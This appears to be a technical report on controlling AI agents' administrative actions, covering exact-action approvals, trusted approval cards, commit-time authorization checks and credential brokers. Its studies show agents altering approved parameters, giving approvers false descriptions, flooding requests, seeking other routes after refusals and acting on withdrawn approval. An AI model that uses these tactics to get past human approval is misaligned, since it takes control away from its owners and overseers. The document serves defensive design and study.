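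Removing 16 checks from HCP, one at a time, showed that a test suite can pass even when an important check is missing. Without the check that matched requests to permissions, six more attacks succeeded, but seven of the removals let no additional attack through. Narrower tests, such as attaching a valid approval to an altered request, still exposed six of those seven missing checks. The other removal, of the audit log, affected only the evidence.

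The writes and deliveries in this benchmark were entries in local lists, so blocking one doesn't show that a real database would refuse a DELETE, that every server would apply a revocation, or that an approval would still work only once after a crash. HCP kept its audit log in memory, and Liu assumed that the host and the code connecting it to each tool were trustworthy. The connecting code runs in the same process as HCP, so if it were malicious, it could call HCP's internal functions. None of the attacks involved an administrative login or a policy import.

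Later experiments covered some of these gaps. In simulated tasks from AgentDojo, gpt-6.1-sol never attempted the attacker's action, although it read the planted text in 141 of 144 sessions. Without protection, deepseek-v4-pro achieved four attacker goals. The gateway blocked all seven of its attack calls and HCP blocked all three, but the differences in attack success were not statistically significant. In a second set of tasks without attacks, models completed 68 of 69 with no controls, 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with HCP.

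Liu also tested HCP and the gateway with real MCP servers on an isolated network. HCP added about 0.3 milliseconds to a file copy that normally took 2.3, and the gateway added 0.1 or less. Both stopped a write to a file the agent had no permission to change. But when the agent read a secret and included it as ordinary text in a message to a permitted destination, both delivered the message. Keeping the secret inside HCP and giving the agent only a reference to it prevented this, unless the agent already knew the secret from elsewhere.

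## How can a person approve one exact administrative action?

To approve one exact action, a person has to sign a description of that action shown on a screen the agent can't influence. The service then has to confirm, just before acting, that the approval still applies. A login isn't enough, because the passkey signs a random challenge that doesn't describe the action. It shows that somebody used an administrator's passkey at a certain moment, but not that the person agreed to delete a particular disk volume or load a particular policy.

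### Step-up and approval

Step-up means requiring a fresh, stronger authentication before a sensitive action. Many services apply it to the whole session, so after the administrator touches a security key, the service accepts any sensitive request from that browser for the next few minutes. Suppose an administrator steps up at 10:00 to purge a test volume. If a browsing agent in the same session submits a purge of the production volume at 10:02, the service accepts it because the step-up is recent. Limiting the step-up to a single request doesn't solve the problem, since the agent's request might arrive first.

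European rules for online payments require a bank to link the customer's authentication code to the amount and the payee, and to show the customer both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. It argues that an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce the approval, and the approval commits to exactly the action the system then executes.

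Common forms of approval fail one of these tests. A "yes" typed in the agent's own chat could have come from anyone who can write there. A one-time code from the person's phone is harder to fake, but it isn't tied to a specific action, so an agent can use it for an action the person didn't approve.

### Binding an approval to one purge

Effect binding ties an approval cryptographically to the exact action and parameters that the service will execute. Suppose an administrator's command-line tool sends admin.example.com a request to purge volume vol-4821. The steps below follow ASU, a gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built for their tests, with details adapted to the records platform.

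1. Canonical form. The service writes the action as a description, Δ, with the fields in a fixed order and format, so that the same action always produces the same text. It rejects any field it doesn't recognize.

```json
{
  "action": "volume.purge",
  "expires": 1791364200,
  "requested_by": "administrator-17",
  "volume": "vol-4821",
  "volume_version": 7
}
```

2. Hash. The service stores Δ and calculates *h* = SHA-256(Δ).
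3. Challenge. It puts *h* in a short record with an approval number and a fresh random number, and hashes that record to get the challenge. The record needs labelled fields. If the service simply joined the values, approval 12 with random number 34 and approval 1 with random number 234 would both give "1234".
4. Signature. The approver's phone shows the details of the purge. If the approver agrees, the passkey signs the challenge as it would for a login.
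5. Comparison and execution. The service verifies the signature, marks the approval as used and executes the Δ it stored. If the tool sends the parameters again, the service hashes them and compares the result with *h*.

If a compromised program changes the volume to vol-4812 after the administrator has signed, the new description has a different hash, so the comparison fails. ASU then returns the error "effect_mismatch" and executes nothing. Replacing the stored hash as well wouldn't help the attacker, because the signature covers a challenge calculated from the original hash.

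| What happens | What stops the wrong purge |
|---|---|
| A program changes the volume after the signature | The hash no longer matches |
| A program changes the volume before the signature | Only the approver, who has to notice the wrong volume |
| A program sends the approval a second time | The service has marked it as used |
| The tool asks for the purge an hour later | The approval has expired |
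| Somebody stores new data on vol-4821 after the signature | The volume is no longer at version 7, if the service checks this when it acts |

For a policy import, Δ would contain a hash of the new policy and its classifications, along with the number of the version that the reviewers compared it with.

OpenPort's preflight hash is similar but does a different job. An agent can ask the server to preview a risky write, and the server returns

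*h* = SHA-256(canon(*t*, *x*, *I*(*t*, *x*)))

where *t* is the tool, *x* its parameters, *I* the impact that the server has calculated, and canon puts them in canonical form. If a rule requires a preview, the agent has to send this hash with its later request, and the server refuses to execute the request automatically unless the hash matches its own calculation. This catches an agent that writes a different request the second time, and also an impact that has changed since the preview. But the agent itself receives the hash and sends it back, so a match doesn't show that a person agreed to anything.

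An approval request in OpenPort identifies the draft by number, and the specification doesn't require the approver to sign the draft's contents. Zhu and colleagues describe an optional "state witness", a hash of the resource's current version that the server checks again at execution. The field "volume_version" in Δ has the same purpose.

### What the approver sees

Effect binding doesn't help if the approver authorizes an action on the wrong volume. Kodathala and colleagues assume that an attacker fully controls the agent and everything it can reach, including its computer and its chat with the user. The agent may lie about what it is doing, change parameters after an approval, or send a flood of requests. They assume that the gateway and the user's phone are trustworthy, and that the user is honest but may be inattentive.

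They defend against lies with trusted rendering, in which the gateway produces the approval card from Δ rather than the agent's description. The card's title lists every recipient or other target. The card also marks invisible characters, which could otherwise push part of a request off the screen, and puts the agent's explanation in a closed box labelled untrusted.

In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds a hidden copy to another address but omits it from its description of the action. Kodathala and colleagues showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers, since some agents already send approval requests to a model. All 15 approved it when they saw only the agent's description and refused it when they saw the trusted card.

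| Test | Attack success without the protection | Attack success with ASU |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alters or reuses a request after approval (four kinds of attack) | 100% | 0% |
| The agent gives a false description (609 cases), and a simulated approver compares what it sees with the task | 54% | 3% |
| Fifteen language models judge 23 attacks | 70% | 2% |

The result in the first row follows almost directly from the design, because an approval that names no action can be used for any action. The results in the other rows depend on the approver. When the simulated approver believed whatever explanation was on the screen, the trusted card made no difference, and attacks still succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the agent's explanation reduced this to 5%. The language models did about equally well with and without the explanation. An administrator's card for a purge does not need the agent's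 explanation, so leaving it out is safer.

The trusted card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, compared with none when they had only the agent's description. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of those refusals, and without those refusals the rate would have been about 2%. None of the approvers in these tests was a person.

A card for a purge should show facts the service has looked up, such as the volume's environment, its size and the backups the purge would also delete. In the PocketOS case, a card showing "production" from the hosting company's own records would have contradicted the agent's stated guess about staging. The card should also show the permanent identifier next to the name, because people can rename volumes. Kodathala and colleagues found a related weakness in the sample card for Google's Agent Payments Protocol. The protocol binds a payment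 to the merchant's identifier, but the card displays a name the merchant chooses, so two different payees can look the same.

They then tested whether a separate phone improves on a trusted card on the agent's own computer. The phone made no difference in 137 of 140 comparisons, and an unrelated option caused the differences in the other three. But no experiment tampered with the computer's display, so these tests couldn't show the phone's main advantage, its separate screen. A coding agent that runs under the administrator's user account may be able to change what appears on the computer's screen.

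Even approval on a phone depends on the web page showing the person the action they are signing. A passkey signs the challenge without displaying it, so a compromised page at admin.example.com could show one volume and obtain a signature for another. The signature therefore proves which action the key signed, but not what the person saw. Kodathala and colleagues explicitly assume in their machine-checked proofs that the page displays the correct action. When they removed that assumption, the proof software found this attack.

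Many tools for building agents don't yet reliably bind an approval to the exact action a person approved. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three kept the approved action fixed, and Google's Agent Development Kit did so only partly. In LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and one CrewAI mechanism, another party or later code could change the action after it was approved. The researchers judged that none of the ten tools they reviewed produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

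### Keeping the approval channel away from the agent

*Agents of Chaos* includes a case in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. It received two confirmations, but both came from the person who had requested the reset, in the same conversation, and that person wasn't the agent's owner. Mouzouni (2026), in *Context Kubernetes*, sets three conditions for approving a high-stakes action:

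- The approval channel is outside the environment in which the agent runs.
- The agent can neither read the channel nor write to it.
- The approver has to use a separate authentication factor.

Mouzouni compared these conditions with the published security documentation of four commercial platforms. The results describe the platforms as of April 2026.

| Platform | How a person approves | Outside the agent's environment? | Closed to the agent? | Separate factor? |
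|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | By answering an email | Partly | No | No |
| Salesforce Agentforce | In the agent's conversation | No | No | No |
| AWS Bedrock | Through the session that runs the agent | No | No | No |
| Google Vertex AI | Within the agent's session | No | No | No |

Copilot Studio sends its request by email but returns the answer as data that later steps in the agent's workflow can read. AWS also has a policy engine that runs outside the agent's code, which Mouzouni considers the strongest policy isolation in the survey. However, that engine can only allow or refuse an action, and can't send a request to a person through a separate channel.

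These products change quickly, so a company should check the current documentation before relying on the table. In a later result from Kodathala and colleagues, version 2.12.0 of the Agent Development Kit, the software behind the Google entry, rejected all five confirmations that didn't match the pending request. But the approval step still ran in the agent's own process, and anyone able to write to the stored session could change the approved parameters.

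Mouzouni's prototype uses a one-time code and passed all eight isolation tests, which included rejecting expired codes, reused codes and 100 wrong codes. The tests simulated the separate channel, so they didn't cover a real phone or message service.

Mouzouni's three conditions protect the approval channel but not the content of the approval, so a one-time code can meet them all without naming an action. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, the attack succeeded every time an agent changed the parameters after the user had supplied such a code. The rule against reading the channel also matters more for a code than for a signature bound to one action, because anyone who sees an unused code can use it, while a signature for purging vol-4821 can't approve anything else.

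On the records platform, the administrator opens the approval page at admin.example.com on a phone. If an assistant on that phone can operate the screen, the approval channel is no longer outside the agent's environment, and the administrator needs another device.

### Checking authority when the action takes effect

An approval can be genuine and exact but out of date. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 security advisories about flaws that vendors had since fixed in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the product executed. For example, one dialog showed a command but hid some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. The counts don't show how common these failures are, because the advisories were selected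 under strict rules and 13 of them concern OpenClaw.

Binding an approval to the complete action protects against hidden arguments. To protect against a script being rewritten after approval, the approval also has to include the script's hash, which the service recalculates when it runs the command.

People can also withdraw an approval. Santos-Grueiro tested the effect of withdrawal on three tasks from τ-bench, a public set of customer-service tests. The owner withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change to the customer's data. Without another permission check, the agents made the forbidden change in 13 of 15 runs, and the benchmark scored all 13 as successes because its scoring uses only the final data. When the service checked the permission as it made each change, no forbidden change occurred in any of the 15 runs.

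A coding test had similar results. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each fixed software bugs and published the result, in four runs per condition. After the owner silently withdrew approval for production, all 12 runs still published there if the service checked only the code and its destination. When the service checked the approval at publication, none did. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent instead published to a staging system, which had its own approval and was the fallback named in the agent's instructions.

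Telling the agent about a change helps, but not reliably. Another set of tests presented each model with 36 changes to an approval or to a fact the approval depended on.

| Model | Unauthorized completions without a notice | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 |

A notice also can't help if the change comes after the model's last turn. In tests with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, the owner changed the approval or the data while a write was waiting for a person's answer. LangChain then carried out all 28 writes without checking again or returning to the model. In matching runs, an added check blocked all 28.

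Santos-Grueiro calls the remedy commit-time authorization. When a change becomes permanent, the service must have one complete justification that is valid at that moment. The justification must include an approval for that exact action that is still in force, and the facts the approval relied on must still be true.

A service that checks the approval and the facts separately can carry out an action that nobody currently approves. Suppose Alice approves purging vol-4821 at version 7, when it is empty. Somebody then stores files on it, which makes it version 8. Bob approves purging version 8 and later withdraws his approval. A check for an approval that hasn't been withdrawn finds Alice's, and a check for an approval of the current version finds Bob's. Both checks pass, although nobody now approves purging version 8. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this error only in constructed cases, but it is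 easy to make when different programs check the approval and the volume.

On the records platform, one database transaction can do the whole check. It locks the records of the approval, the approver's role and the volume, and confirms that:

- the approval is live, unexpired and unused
- the approver is still an administrator
- the volume is still at version 7

The same transaction then marks the approval as used and the volume as purged. The service refuses the purge if the approval is withdrawn before the transaction, but a later withdrawal has no effect. The storage system erases the data after the transaction, when the purge can no longer be cancelled, so the console should offer a cancel button only until the transaction begins.

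If a separate service holds the approvals, it can issue a reservation that covers this exact purge, works once and expires quickly. The storage service uses up the reservation as it commits the purge. However, a reservation can remain valid after an approver withdraws the approval. If that happens one second after a ten-second reservation was issued, the purge may still go ahead.

Santos-Grueiro's extra component added less than a millisecond to the average time for a complete operation, which was about 50 milliseconds. That delay is trivial for a purge. But the check covers only the facts listed in the policy. If the policy didn't list the volume's version, the service would purge the new files as well.

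### How many requests can a person judge?

There is no well-supported estimate of how many approvals a person can judge properly in a day, but people make many mistakes even with a few. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-in-the-loop condition approved 96 of 238 prompts (40%) for actions that went beyond the agent's task. Participants who had written a permission policy beforehand approved 133 of 199 (67%). They were prompted only about actions that their policies had left open, so the higher rate doesn't show that writing a policy made people careless.

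Experiments of this kind are short. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), for instance, gave each of its 80 volunteers 12 decisions, which is too few to show how somebody judges the hundredth request of the day. Reports from everyday use suggest that many people stop judging requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of these, the user had turned prompts off, sometimes to avoid hundreds of them in one session. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information, such as what a script would do when run.

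A long record of approvals is weak evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a wish to keep the work moving. It also notes that agents look for another route when a request is refused, so one refusal may lead to several more requests.

Suppose an approver wrongly accepts a bad request with probability *p*, and an attacker gets *n* independent chances. The probability that at least one succeeds is

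1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If two people must approve and their mistakes are independent, *p*² replaces *p*. The table uses *p* = 0.4, close to the 40% above. Administrators reviewing a purge might make far fewer mistakes, so the comparison between the columns matters more than the exact values.

| Chances | One approver | Two independent approvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 16% |
| 3 | 78% | 41% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 97% |

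Limits on requests reduce *n*. ASU allows one pending card per session and three per user, and blocks a requester after three refusals. In simulations, these limits cut the success rate of request flooding from 100% to between 45% and 60%. Kodathala and colleagues could test seven tools for flooding, and none limited the number of pending approvals within a run.

A second approver helps only if the two people decide independently. If the second sees that a colleague has approved and signs without reading, the risk stays at *p*. The service should hide the first decision until the second person has made theirs. It should also send both people the facts it looked up, because two people who read the same misleading description are likely to make the same mistake.

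Batching reduces interruptions but makes each decision harder. An administrator could sign one Δ that lists 50 volumes by identifier, and the service would purge exactly those 50. But one production volume among 49 test volumes is easy to miss, and refusing the batch delays 49 legitimate purges. The service can reduce both problems by removing unusual items from the batch, such as any volume in production or in recent use, and requiring separate approval for them.

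Approving a whole category of future requests is riskier than approving a fixed list. ASU has an "allow similar" option with strict limits. With a simulated approver who approved 30% of requests without reading them, the option raised one attack's success rate from 30% to 70%, because a single careless approval also covered later requests.

Asking for approval less often can help, but the effect depends on which actions still require it. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who became less careful with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything and in 62% when it never asked. When it asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, but most of the successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of the three policies changed with the assumptions about the approver's tiredness.

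On the records platform, administrators mainly have to approve early purges, policy imports and unusual watchers. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether a person can undo the action. An approval card for an early purge can also show the date of the scheduled purge, so an administrator with no reason to hurry can refuse and let the recovery window run.

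## Can agents carry out administrative work safely?

An agent can do some administrative work safely if it never holds a credential that can change the system, and if the actions it can trigger are few and limited. The approvals in the previous section need a person who is available to review each request, but some administrative work can't wait that long, and some comes in quantities that nobody could review.

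There are three positions on how close an agent should get to the administrative path:

- No access. Agents never reach it, even indirectly.
- Proposals. An agent investigates and drafts a change, and a person carries it out.
- Brokered actions. An agent asks a broker to carry out one limited action. The broker holds the credential, and a person need not approve each request.

Giving agents no access is the easiest rule to test, because the administrative service has to reject every agent. It suits a company with a few purges and policy imports a month. But staff who tire of retyping an agent's suggestions may let a browsing agent into an administrator's session, which gives the agent far more authority than letting it propose actions would.

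In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue for having agents propose changes for a person to review. They work mainly at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in the United States. For its computer networks, they suggest that an agent could locate a fault and leave an administrator responsible for the repair. The facility already uses agents in a similar way on its particle accelerator. One agent searched two years of archived data for beam monitors that had stopped responding, separated brief glitches from real faults, and identified the worst units for repair. The drawback is that a person still has to judge every change, and a misleading proposal can influence that judgement.

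### Agents that administer identity systems

An identity system controls who can log in and under what conditions, so changing its rules is a control-plane action. Microsoft offers an agent that looks for gaps in the sign-in rules of Entra, its identity service. According to Microsoft, the agent can create a new rule in report-only mode, which records what the rule would have done without enforcing it. It can also suggest introducing the rule in five phases, starting with small, low-risk groups. Microsoft says an administrator with at least the Security Administrator role then reviews, edits and accepts the plan.

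Proposing a rule this way is sensible because people can see its likely effects before it locks anyone out, but it protects the system only if the agent's own credential can't activate the rule. During the preview, the agent ran as the user who had enabled it. Microsoft advised against using accounts that receive their administrative role only when needed, because the agent might then fail to authenticate. The agent therefore relied on a person's standing authority. Nobody could stop a run once it had started.

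Microsoft reports that the agent can examine up to 150 applications and 300 users in one run, and that it finds an average of 26 policy gaps per customer per month. That is slightly more than one per working day, so an administrator could review them all.

TwoGenIdentity, a company that sells identity software, demonstrates an agent with more direct control. It manages Keycloak, an open-source identity system, through about 31 tools for users, roles, login procedures and other settings. The agent can list users after the person using it logs in normally, but the tool server blocks deleting a user until that person logs in again with a passkey.

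The passkey login produces a stronger token, which goes to the agent and the tool server. The design omits an OAuth extension that can describe a particular action in a token, so the login appears to strengthen the session without approving a specific deletion. The agent also has no client registration of its own, which makes its requests harder to distinguish from the user's. The demonstration shows that the procedure works but doesn't test it against attacks.

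### When waiting for a person is costly

Incident response is the best argument for brokered actions. Suppose a thief uses a stolen agent key at 02:00 to copy 50 customer records a second. The thief copies 60,000 records if an administrator takes 20 minutes to wake up, sign in and revoke the key, but only 500 if a monitoring agent can have the key suspended after ten seconds.

It is also hard for administrators to approve every change in a large fleet. If 10,000 machines each need one configuration change a month, administrators would have to approve about 455 changes every working day, or roughly one a minute.

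Much administrative work doesn't need an agent. A fixed rule can suspend a key that is used to read too many records, and an ordinary script can update machines. An agent is more useful when somebody has to decide which response fits an unfamiliar problem. Du and colleagues recommend that agents choose from tested routines and supply limited parameters, while ordinary code checks the request and carries it out.

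The best candidates for brokered actions reduce access and destroy nothing. In the notation used for policy imports, such an action satisfies

Eff_after(*c*) ⊆ Eff_before(*c*)

for every caller *c*, and leaves all data recoverable. Suspending a token passes this test. It can still do harm, because a misled agent might suspend every administrator or pause the watcher that raises a security alarm. The broker should exempt those accounts and watchers, limit the number of suspensions, and alert a person who can reverse them.

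| Work on the records platform | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
| Compare a draft policy with the current one | The agent does it with read-only access |
| Suspend an agent's credential or pause an ordinary watcher | The agent asks the broker, within fixed limits |
| Purge records early, import a policy or add an administrator | The agent may draft the request, and people approve the exact action |
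| Change the broker's own rules or keys | People only |

### How the Sovereign Execution Broker works

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker for changes to cloud systems. In the paper's example, an agent tries to open port 443 on a firewall to a range of internal addresses.

1. No standing credentials. The agent can read the system and submit proposals, but holds no credential that can change it. The cloud's access rules reject changes from everyone except the broker and the temporary identities it creates.
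2. Certificate. A separate admission service checks the proposal against company policy and signs a certificate for that one action. The certificate includes the operation, target, parameters, validity period, policy version, evidence about the system's state and a one-time number.
3. Checks. The broker verifies the signature and confirms that the request matches the certificate, which must be unexpired, unused and issued under the current policy. It also checks that the target hasn't changed too much since admission. A shared revocation counter lets an administrator cancel all outstanding certificates at once by increasing it.
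4. Reservation. The broker records the one-time number in a database before it acts. The database can't store the same certificate and number twice, so only one of two simultaneous copies can proceed.
5. Temporary identity. The broker obtains a credential for that operation on that target. It lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 15 minutes on AWS, the shortest time AWS allows. If AWS can't restrict the credential to port 443, a proxy controlled by the broker checks the port before forwarding the request.
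6. Record. The broker signs a record of the attempted change and its result. It also signs a record of every refusal.

If any check fails, the broker creates no credential. If it can't reach the service that holds the revocation counter, it refuses requests once its stored copy of the counter is more than five seconds old. After a crash, it treats a reserved certificate as used, and the agent must apply for a new one, unless the broker can prove that it never attempted the change.

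He and Yu ran a prototype on AWS and Kubernetes. It added a median of 28 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 137 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change, where most of the delay came from checking the firewall's current state and obtaining a credential. Revocations took effect within 5.2 seconds.

He and Yu tested the prototype in nine attack and failure scenarios, with 1,000 cases each, and it allowed no unauthorized change. They also simulated 50 crashes. Nothing changed in the 25 that happened before the broker contacted the cloud. In the other 25, the broker later recorded the correct result and made no duplicate change.

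These results support the checks inside the broker. However, none of the nine scenarios tested whether the cloud rejects changes sent to it directly, which the design depends on. The strictest state check also has a drawback, because it rejects a request if anything about the target has changed, even just a label or description. In a simulated workload, it rejected 4.2% of requests for this reason.

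The broker also can't check whether the admission service should have issued a certificate. If that service approves requests automatically, the agent's effective authority, Eff, includes every action the service would approve, even though the agent holds no administrative credential.

### Single-use grants in KedgeFlow

A change can go wrong even with a valid certificate. Two tasks might use the same permission at once, or an agent might repeat a request because it never received the reply. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses both problems with a signed grant for one exact action. Each grant draws on an allowance that the agent can use only once. A replacement grant draws on the same allowance, so reissuing a grant doesn't permit a second action.

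A gateway first checks the grant and marks the allowance as used in a shared database. It then obtains a credential for the target, checks the current policy again and sends the request. If the reply is lost, the gateway records the outcome as unknown and leaves the allowance marked as used.

Like the purge approvals in the previous section, the grant specifies which version of the resource may be changed. The target should ideally check that version in the same step as it makes the change. However, the Sovereign Execution Broker reads the target's state before sending the change, so the state could change in between.

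All 58 tests of the KedgeFlow prototype passed. In 6,560 attempts to spend 82 allowances, exactly one attempt succeeded for each allowance. When 32 calls used one grant at the same time, the gateway made only one change. In another test, when a change succeeded but the reply was lost, the gateway refused the agent's second request.

The tests ran on one workstation with a scripted agent and a simulated target. They did not include database crashes or a real cloud service. When the policy was deliberately lax, the gateway carried out a harmful change because the grant for it was valid.

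He and Yu describe a problem that single-use grants can't solve. A service has three servers and needs two to keep running. Two agents each receive a grant to take a different server out of service. Both grants are valid and both servers are at the expected version, but if both agents proceed, only one server remains.

### Should one service make every decision?

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that separate decisions can together permit something nobody authorized. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential document and to email people outside the company. If the network, login and data systems each check only their own part, they could all approve an email that summarizes the document.

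Tallam's answer is to have one service, the "reasoning plane", make the decision. It takes into account the agent's plan, what the agent has already done in the session, and everyone who delegated authority to it. Four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) then enforce the decision. An agent's authority is the intersection of the permissions held by each party in the delegation chain:

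*K*₁ ∩ *K*₂ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ

If an administrator who can purge records delegates work to an agent that can't, the agent still can't purge them.

A separate administrative relying party appears to be the kind of independent decision-maker that Tallam criticizes. Suppose the agent reads payroll records and then asks a broker to create a watcher that sends updates to an outside accountant. The agent service allows the read. The administrative service allows the watcher because it recognizes the broker's credential and the accountant's address is on the list of approved recipients, although the company approved that address only for invoices. Both services follow their rules, yet the payroll data leaves the company despite the separate credentials.

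If a single decision-maker mistakes an agent for an administrator and every other component follows its decision, that one error allows a purge.

Shared decision logic with separate credentials and enforcement addresses both problems, provided that either side can refuse. For a request *r* and a history *h* of the agent's actions, the rule is

allow(*r*) = *J*(*r*, *h*) ∧ *A*(*r*)

where *J* is the joint decision and *A* is the administrative service's own check of the issuer, audience and exact approval. *J* can refuse the payroll watcher because its history includes the earlier read. *A* can reject an agent's token even if *J* has wrongly approved the request.

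Tallam's design is compatible with this rule because it stops an action if an enforcing system's own constraints conflict with the decision. But it also lets some systems enforce less sensitive decisions later and reverse the action if enforcement fails. A purge can't be reversed, so all its checks have to finish before it starts.

Du and colleagues propose a similar compromise. Agents would find tools and submit tasks through a common interface, while each underlying system would keep its own permissions and limits, so the facility would not have to put all privileges in one service.

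The joint decision depends on a complete history. If an attacker controls the agent service and can leave out the payroll read, *J* has no basis for refusing the watcher. A single decision-maker also doesn't automatically solve the three-server problem. It could approve both requests while all three servers are still running, unless it reserves the first server before considering the second request.

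Tallam has measured only the decision software, using simulated agents and enforcement systems. The software calculated the correct authority for all 5,000 random delegation chains. It took an average of about 5 to 15 microseconds per decision, so speed seems unlikely to be a problem. In a replay of the document example, it restricted the agent's permissions after the agent read confidential material. These tests don't show how often the software would catch harmful combinations in a real company.

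### The broker as a target

A broker removes powerful credentials from many agents but puts the power to obtain them in one place, so an attacker who controls the broker can use every role it can obtain. Tallam acknowledges a similar danger for the reasoning plane and suggests checking its decisions against independently protected audit records. This check could reveal an unauthorized purge, but only after the purge had begun.

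Limiting what the broker can do is safer. On the records platform, the broker can have its own client registration and credential at admin.example.com, with permission only to suspend agent credentials and pause ordinary watchers. The administrative service enforces those limits and continues to reject the agents' tokens. An attacker who takes over the broker can disrupt the company's work but can't purge records or import a policy. A company that also wants agents to configure servers can use a second broker with different permissions.

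### Emergency access when the broker fails

If the Sovereign Execution Broker stops, agents can't make any changes. The design by He and Yu includes emergency access for people, often called "break-glass" access. An authorized operator signs an override under a separate emergency policy, and the broker verifies the signature, carries out the action and sends an alert.

This helps if the broker is working but can't reach the revocation service. It doesn't help if the broker itself is down, because the broker has to verify the override. The cloud would also reject the operator's direct request if its rules allowed changes only from the broker. The company therefore needs an emergency account that those rules already exempt.

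The problem is smaller on the records platform, because administrators sign in at admin.example.com without using the broker. If the broker fails, they can still suspend credentials themselves. They need an emergency account only if the administrative service also fails.

The company should keep the key to that account in a safe and never on a machine where an agent runs. Each use should alert every administrator, and a second person should review it afterwards. The account should be able to restart services, revoke credentials and return to the previous policy, but not purge records or import a new policy. Otherwise an attacker could cause an outage in the hope that staff would turn to a route with fewer checks. Administrators should practise using the account with the broker and the administrative service switched off.

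### Who administers the broker?

Anyone who controls the broker's code, the certificate signing key or the cloud's access rules can defeat the broker's protections. He and Yu say that administrators may be malicious, yet they assume that the signing keys and access rules are trustworthy, even though administrators maintain both in most companies. A company can reduce this risk by having different people manage the admission service and the broker, and by requiring two people to approve changes to either.

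Changes to the broker's settings must not go through the broker itself. If an agent could obtain a certificate to add "purge" to the broker's permitted actions, it could then request a purge. Administrators should make these changes through admin.example.com, with an approval for the exact change, and the broker's credential should have no permission to alter the broker's settings.

Routine maintenance can also weaken the broker. If an administrator restores its database from a backup, any grant that an agent has used since that backup looks unused again, and the agent may be able to repeat the action. *KedgeFlow* warns against restoring allowances in this way. One precaution is to keep the revocation counter outside the database and increase it after every restoration. All earlier grants then stop working, and agents have to apply again for any action they still need.
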